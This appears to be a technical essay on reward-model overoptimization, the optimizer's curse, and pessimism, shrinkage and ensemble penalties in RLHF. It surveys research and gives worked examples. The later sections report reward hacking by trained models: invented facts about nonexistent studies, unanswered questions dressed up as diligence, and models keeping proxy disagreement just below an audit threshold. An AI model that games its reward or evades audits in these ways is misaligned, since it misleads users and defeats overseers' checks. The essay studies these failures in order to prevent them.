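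In their other example, the truth is among the hypotheses and shrinkage itself causes the error. Each refugee has a characteristic x, which averages zero, and goes to one of two cities. The outcome is bx in either city, where b is a fixed positive number, so the assignment has no effect. But nearly everyone in the data went to city B, which makes it hard to tell whether x affects outcomes in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero, attributes half the effect to x in both cities and half to x in B only. For someone with x = −1, it predicts −b in city B and −b/2 in city A. The model therefore recommends sending everyone with a negative x to A, and forecasts an average gain of about 0.2b when the actual gain is zero. Here a penalty on the rarely tried city would help, because the data do leave its effect uncertain.

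Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise expected employment. The standard method still gave an estimated gain of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates for real programmes. This doesn't prove that the published gains are false, and the team behind one of those estimates has since produced new ones that don't rely on a predictive model. But the method is common. Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 papers in one management journal, and 53 used a version of it.

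A model may also leave out something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a world with x units of happiness and y of beauty, where true value is x + y and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximizes happiness alone ends up at about (4.25, 0), so true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it had started at (2, 2), true value would have risen slightly, so leaving something out isn't always harmful. But if no hypothesis includes beauty, the worst-case rule protects it no better than the average does.

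### What worst-case reasoning guarantees

If the truth is in the agent's set of hypotheses, an action's expected value is at least its worst-case value over that set. This lower bound holds whatever probabilities the agent gives the hypotheses, so it protects against wrong probabilities but not against a missing hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build an agent on this idea. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case value over those models. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. It does so when it believes the mentor might earn much more reward, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.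 Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E (within a very broad class), consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the evidence can't separate this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks something else or asks the mentor. If w is the prior weight of that model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

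1 − (1 − β)/w.

Nobody has to describe E in advance, which is especially useful for hazards like the lava that Alice never thought of. But the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, and at β = 0.95 the formula gives no guarantee. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, and the calculation is intractable for any rich set of models. The theorem does not correct ordinary overestimates either, because once a habit such as the goblin metaphors has appeared, it has a precedent, and the agent may go on overvaluing it.

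Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether pessimism is the best policy for an agent that must choose from a fixed set of past data. They compared rules that score each action by

average observed reward + α/√(number of observations).

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero a neutral one and a positive α an optimistic one. Each rule is judged by its minimax regret, which is its expected regret in the problem where it does worst. For a wide range of α on both sides of zero, this regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Berman and colleagues cite similar results for experiments, where choosing the highest raw average is close to minimax in large samples.

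The rules still behave very differently on particular problems. The table gives expected regret when one action's value is known exactly and every other action has a single score with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The pessimistic rule subtracts 2 from each noisy score, and the optimistic rule adds 2.

| Problem | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known action worth 1, one other worth 0 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
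| Known action worth 0, one other worth 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Known action worth 1, 99 others worth 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pessimism works well when the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, while optimism needs them to cover all the bad ones, which is a much stricter condition when there are many actions. In simulations, Xiao and colleagues found that as the number of actions increased, the pessimistic rule was the best of the three they compared on a growing share of problems. They also proved that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every problem.

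They did find one standard that favours pessimism, which is to divide a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. The reason is a short chain of inequalities. If every action's true value lies within its confidence interval, then

best value − chosen value ≤ best value − chosen action's lower bound ≤ best value − best action's lower bound.

The last quantity is at most the width of the best action's interval, so a pessimistic agent loses little whenever the data give a precise estimate of that action's value. Under this standard, the agent is not penalized for missing good actions that the data barely cover, which a designer may or may not want.

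The neutral rule in this comparison uses raw averages, not posterior means. In the last row of the table, it suffers from the full optimizer's curse, so part of pessimism's advantage there comes from correcting selection bias. An agent whose prior reflected how rarely untested actions beat the known one would also choose correctly in that row. When Petrik and colleagues found earlier that a lower bound can raise regret, they were comparing it with posterior means.

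### Choosing between a better prior and a penalty

A designer who can describe how the prior is wrong should correct it. If actions valued at 2.84 have turned out to be worth 1.77, for example, the agent should keep less of each score, and adding a penalty as well would count the same error twice. If the errors vary between actions and the designer can measure them on similar actions, the agent should shrink its estimates again by the measured amount.

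Where no such measurements exist, the case for a penalty depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the winning candidate scored 3.55. Its expected value is 2.84 if τ = 2 and 1.77 if τ = 1, and the agent could instead take a fallback that is certainly worth 2. An agent that assumes τ = 2 and subtracts one posterior standard deviation, 0.89, values the candidate at 1.95 and takes the fallback. On average, this choice loses 0.84 if τ = 2 and gains 0.23 if τ = 1. The penalty is therefore justified only if the designer, after seeing the scores, thinks the probability that τ = 1 is above 79%.

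Now suppose the bad case is a hazard unlike any the agent has met, and the candidate is worth −20 in that case. A 4% chance of this hazard is then enough to justify taking the fallback. A designer who can estimate this probability even roughly should put it into the prior, as Armstrong recommends, and let the agent maximize expected value. A penalty is the better choice when the designer can't estimate the probability, the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain, and a fallback of known value is available. The designer should base the penalty's size on how much average reward is worth giving up for the protection, because the posterior standard deviation doesn't measure how wrong the prior is.

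Neither method helps against an error that all the hypotheses share, such as the straight line fitted to the doses. The designer can instead test the recommended action before relying on it, or limit how hard the agent searches. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes tying that limit to how reliable the agent's estimate of its goal is. For example, the agent can pick at random from the ten best of 100 sampled answers instead of taking the top one. With τ = σ = 1, this lowers the average true value from 1.77 to about 1.2, but it can make a given bad answer at most ten times as likely as in the original sampling, compared with up to a hundred times for best-of-100.

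## Setting and checking a penalty on a learned reward model

Nobody can list a reward model's errors in advance, so most penalties in use are simple rules that lower an output's score when several reward models disagree about it or when it looks unlike familiar outputs. Such a rule may correct the optimizer's curse, add an aversion to uncertainty, or do both. Its effect depends on what happens to the errors once a system selects for high scores.

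### How optimization finds a reward model's errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

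They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, that divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-N: d(a − c·d), and reinforcement learning: d(a − c·ln d),

where a and c are constants that depend on the proxy model and its training data. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2c and is back at its starting level at d = a/c, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at N = 19, for example, the whole gain has gone by about N = 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then held up to N = 60,000.

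The optimizer's curse alone cannot produce this fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula as in the normal model, in which true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Heavy-tailed noise could also cause a fall. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because in Gao and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning, retraining the proxy k times on fresh labels adds c·d·ln k to the final gold score but does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

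Unlike best-of-N, which only picks from answers the model already gives, reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how quickly the proxy's errors then gain influence. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of size β multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's probability is therefore multiplied by a factor e^(1/β) times as large as the factor for an equally good answer without the error. This ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

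In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from both families. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the gold score. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

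With independent normal errors, the unsupported share of the gain would stay the same throughout training. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the model was finding new errors as it learned. These errors depended on the proxy. The Qwen proxy gave higher rewards to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave higher rewards to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before this training. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

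Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when a Qwen model was trained against the Qwen proxy, but for none of it under best-of-256. A correction fitted to best-of-N results may therefore fail for a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that never train a separate reward model.

### What the ensemble rules correct

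Several reward models trained on the same task form an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant that the designer sets

Taking the mean reduces errors that the members don't share. This makes the scores more accurate, but it applies neither shrinkage nor aversion, and the winner's mean score is still too high. In the earlier case of 100 candidates with τ = σ = 1, one reward model overestimates the winner by 1.77. The mean of five models overestimates it by 0.46 if their errors are independent, but by 1.50 if the errors have a correlation of 0.75, so in that case the four extra models barely help.

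Taking the lowest score in the ensemble applies the worst-case rule, with the ensemble's members as the set of hypotheses. With five members and normal errors, the lowest score averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. This isn't shrinkage, because it also lowers the scores of answers below the prior mean, which shrinkage would raise. It can still substitute for a missing correction when the models' scores differ most on the answers they overrate most.

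If the members disagree equally about every answer, the minimum of their scores is just a noisier measurement than the mean. In the example with independent errors, the answer chosen by the mean of five scores is worth 2.29 on average, and the answer chosen by the minimum is worth about 2.1.

The variance penalty has a better claim to be shrinkage. Suppose true values become rarer at a constant rate, so that their density is proportional to e^(−λv), and a score x has normal noise with variance σ². The posterior density is then proportional to

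exp(−λv − (x − v)²/2σ²),

which is a normal density centred on x − λσ². For scores well above any lower limit on v, subtracting λ times the noise variance gives exactly the posterior mean. Under a normal prior, the right λ is (x − μ₀)/(τ² + σ²), which depends on the score. It is 1.2 for the familiar action A that scored 1.5 and 0.6 for the unfamiliar action B that scored 3, and it is negative for any score below the prior mean.

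The same formula also describes risk aversion, as in Compte and Postlewaite's model, so the formula alone doesn't show whether a designer is correcting for the curse or being risk averse. When five ensemble members have independent errors, their disagreement is on average four times the variance of the error in their mean. A λ of 0.5 therefore corrects for a prior in which values fall off at a rate of 2, meaning that an answer one point better is about 14% as common.

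Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five proxies, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and tested best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500. With the wrong labels, the gold score eventually fell when they selected by the ensemble's mean, but not when they used the minimum or the variance penalty, so disagreement among the proxies was evidently informative in that setting. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to keep the gold score from falling. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the gain.

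In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and favour answers to which all of them assign high probability. They argue that when two actions have almost equal estimates, it is more reasonable to take the less uncertain one. Shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean also favours that action if both estimates are above the mean, but favours the more uncertain one if both are below it.

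*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case reward. This rule needs no baseline because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the regret. It is still a form of aversion to uncertainty.

### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement among an ensemble's judges can reveal only errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by adding an arbitrary pattern of quality across answers to the true values and subtracting it from every judge's error. The scores and the disagreement stay the same but the shared error changes, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence.

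How much the errors of ensemble members overlap depends on how the members were trained. Coste and colleagues varied only the random seed used in fine-tuning a single pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better when the members also differ in their pretraining seeds. Even these ensembles rewarded some bad behaviour, because every member made similar mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models helps, but they assume that the models' errors average to zero across training runs, which rules out mistakes of this kind.

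If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation ρ, their mean is as precise as that of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5 for panels of four.

They also tested the combining rules on school mathematics problems, using five judges to pick one of 32 answers. The five-judge mean picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. The minimum and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time, but their difference from the mean was well within the margin of error. The test was weak because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, and only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32. Still, the results give no support for assuming that a disagreement penalty will improve on the mean.

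### Two formulas for an uncertain reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward r in the usual objective with a KL penalty of size β. They derive two answers:

Bayesian route: β · ln E[e^(r/β)], and robust route: −β · ln E[e^(−r/β)].

If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the two formulas give μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The first adds a bonus for uncertainty, and the second subtracts an equal penalty.

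The KL objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the possible rewards replaces r with the posterior mean, μ. A Bayesian agent that maximizes the expected objective therefore ignores σ² once it knows μ.

Hahami and colleagues instead average e^(r/β). They use control as inference, which introduces an imaginary event, "this answer is optimal", whose probability is proportional to e^(r/β). The agent then infers which answers are likely given that the event occurred. Because e^(r/β) curves upwards, a chance of a very high reward raises its average more than an equal chance of a very low reward reduces it, so the agent behaves as if it liked risk.

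Suppose one answer is certainly worth 1, another is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, and β = 1. The uncertain answer's value is 1.43 under the Bayesian route, 0.57 under the robust route and 1 under the posterior mean. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50%, the Bayesian route raises the uncertain answer's probability to 61%, the robust route lowers it to 39%, and the posterior mean leaves it at 50%.

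The robust approach assumes an adversary who chooses the distribution of r to minimize the expected reward plus β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The result equals the value that a risk-averse agent with utility −e^(−r/β) would place on the answer. Hahami and colleagues show that this approach includes the ensemble rules as special cases. A very large β gives the mean, a very small β gives the minimum, and a normally distributed r gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

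That value of λ avoids the need to choose the penalty by hand only if the same β limits both how far the policy moves and the adversary. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two βs need not be equal. At the β of 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lose 25 points. The normal formula can give a value below the lowest score in the ensemble, which the exact formula never does. With five members, the estimate of σ² also has a typical error of about 71%.

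Neither formula corrects selection bias by itself. If μ is a raw score, the robust penalty σ²/2β may happen to remove some of the overestimate. If μ is already a posterior mean, the whole penalty reflects aversion to uncertainty.

### A penalty for unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize outputs that are unusual for the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The network predicts well only for similar answers, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward score.

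In the experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The small network trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest percentage at any N in brackets:

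| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty to the reward model raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The penalty alone did almost as well, even though it had no reward estimate to correct, so the gain may not come from correcting for uncertain rewards. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model to the penalty halved the accuracy.

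The penalty must carry information about which answers are correct. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar of 512 answers reached 22.1% accuracy. If familiarity had nothing to do with correctness, this would do no better than N = 1, where there is only one answer and all three methods have the same accuracy. That accuracy can't be above 17.3%, the reward model's best figure.

One example suggests where the information comes from. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The answer ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Typical answers follow the format and may also be right more often, just as the most common answer to a sum is usually right. The choice of features matters too. When the penalty used random features instead of the reward model's own, GSM8K accuracy rose only to 74.9% at best.

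In the terms of the earlier sections, familiar and unfamiliar answers are classes with different prior means. A designer with no aversion to uncertainty could still use that information by predicting correctness from both the reward score and the unfamiliarity measure. On BigBench-Hard, such a fit might give the reward score little or even negative weight. The experiment shows that unfamiliarity is useful for choosing answers, but not whether it helps through better prediction or through caution.

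### Counting the same error twice

A penalty that works well on raw scores can do harm on scores that are already shrunk. With 100 candidates and τ = σ = 1, the winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. A designer who tunes a constant penalty on raw scores will settle on 1.77, which removes the average overestimate. If a colleague later adds shrinkage but keeps the penalty, the winner's adjusted score averages zero. The agent will then tend to prefer a fallback worth 1 and lose about 0.77 each time it does.

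When actions have unequal noise, counting the noise twice can also change which one the agent chooses. Suppose B scores 8, which gives it a posterior mean of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for A. A variance penalty with λ = 0.6, which was the right size when B's raw score was 3, subtracts another 2.4 from B and 0.15 from A. The agent then chooses A, although B is worth 0.4 more on average.

The shrinkage may be hard to see because it can happen inside the reward model. Given enough data, a network trained to predict careful ratings with the smallest squared error learns the average rating of answers with the same features. That average is already a posterior mean for answers like those in training. Some reward models also put a prior on their final layer and output a mean and a variance for each answer, and that mean is also shrunk. A larger KL penalty can also hide the fact that the reward is being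 shrunk twice, since the penalty acts like uniform shrinkage.

### Limiting how hard the system selects

A designer can leave the scores unchanged and select less strongly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If the reward rises and then falls, the turning point is the best selection strength, which they call the hacking threshold.

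For example, rank answers by proxy score from 0 to 1, and suppose the true reward equals the rank u up to 0.9 and is zero above that. Best-of-n then earns

n/(n + 1) · 0.9^(n+1)

on average. That is 0.41 for one answer, 0.49 for three, 0.29 for ten and almost nothing for a hundred, so the best n is three.

Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers, each with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). Raising λ favours higher scores more strongly, but this stops helping at the turning point, where proxy rank and true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers. A third method, best-of-Poisson, uses a random number of answers, which brings it very close to the ideal policy for a given KL divergence.

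The HedgeTune algorithm uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting. In one simulation, where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Weaker selection treats certain and uncertain answers alike, so it is neither shrinkage nor an aversion to uncertainty. It also wastes information when the designer knows where the errors are. In the example with the worthless top tenth, an agent that discarded those answers and took the best of the rest would earn about 0.89 from a hundred answers, versus 0.49 with the best setting of n. HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration, and a designer who has them can also use them to correct the proxy.

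### A check with trusted scores

A designer can find out whether a penalty corrects an error by comparing adjusted scores with trusted ones. The trusted scores may come from careful human evaluators, from an exact test such as whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a stronger model. They must be in the same units as the adjusted scores. The check has four steps:

1. Fix the selection rule and several values of N, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and use prompts that played no part in training the reward model or tuning the penalty.
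2. Run the selection and obtain trusted scores for a random sample of the selected outputs at each N.
3. Average the adjusted score minus the trusted score at each N.
4. Among the selected outputs, test whether the uncertainty measure predicts that difference.

The check needs to score the selected outputs rather than typical ones. In Bastani and colleagues' dose example, the model was accurate for most doses but badly wrong about the one it recommended. The estimate for a selected output must also be compared with that same output's trusted score. Berman and colleagues stress that the gap between that estimate and the best output's value is a different quantity.

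Testing several values of N catches corrections that work only by coincidence. The table shows the average adjusted score minus the average true value when τ = σ = 1:

| N | Raw score | Constant penalty of 1.77 | Shrinkage with b = 0.8 | Shrinkage with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | −0.69 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0 |

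The constant penalty passes only at N = 100. Shrinking too little passes at N = 1, where there is no selection, but does worse as N grows. Only the correct shrinkage passes at every N. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the designer can use successive stages of training in place of N.

The check needs a moderate number of trusted scores. In this example, the true value of a winner varies around its posterior mean with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the trusted scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 150 of them at each N give a standard error of 0.1. A designer who has trusted scores for all M answers to a prompt can reuse them for every smaller n. The answer with the i-th lowest proxy score wins a random group of n with probability

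C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the trusted scores by these probabilities gives the exact average for best-of-n from those answers.

The fourth step matters because errors can cancel to give an average of zero. For example, a rule may overrate unfamiliar outputs by 1 point and underrate familiar ones by 1 point. If the difference still rises with uncertainty, a larger discount for uncertain outputs would correct a real error. The discount is already too large if the difference falls as uncertainty rises. The difference would fall this way under the one-deviation bound on A and B, because the bound's further aversion is twice as large for B.

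If the average difference is zero at every N and uncertainty no longer predicts it, the scores need no further correction for the optimizer's curse. Any penalty the designer adds after that reflects an attitude to uncertainty or serves as insurance.

### Trusted scores can mislead too

Independent noise in the trusted scores doesn't change the average difference, but it makes the judges' errors look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in one trusted score looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because the designer subtracts the same noisy number from every judge's score. With two trusted scores whose errors are independent, the designer can calculate each judge's error against both and use the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the noise averages out. This method worked in their simulations.

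Real trusted scores may not be so independent or so accurate. Two reward models from different families, used as stand-ins for the truth, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a penalty might therefore pass the check against one and fail it against the other. Wang and colleagues found that proxies rated answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too generously, so a trusted model should preferably come from another family. Human evaluators or exact tests are better where they are practical.

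Checking the most suspicious outputs first may not help. Wang and colleagues also audited outputs during training, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and penalizing the model for large gaps between them. For the same number of audits, random ones worked as well as those aimed at outputs on which two proxies disagreed. Preliminary evidence also suggested that models trained under targeted audits learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of outputs instead of 2% improved the model's win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points.

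### Paying for insurance

A designer may still want a penalty after the scores pass the check. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) justify one by showing that similarly trained reward models can disagree. They trained ten models with identical settings on the same data, and the models gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Their method restricts a policy's movement more strongly where the reward is more uncertain.

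In a simulation with three actions, an ordinary policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the cautious policy. The paper describes this as a trade-off between risk and reward, since the ordinary policy may earn more reward when the estimates are accurate. In the paper's theorem, the cautious policy is allowed no more change from the starting policy than the ordinary one, so some of its safety may come from changing less.

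This protection lowers the average reward. In the example where B scores 8, the agent chooses A because A has the higher one-deviation bound, 0.75 against 0.71, and it gives up 0.4 points on average. In return, the level it reaches with 90% probability rises from 0.45 to 0.63. A designer can estimate both changes from trusted scores by running the selection with and without the penalty, and then decide whether the protection is worth the lost reward.
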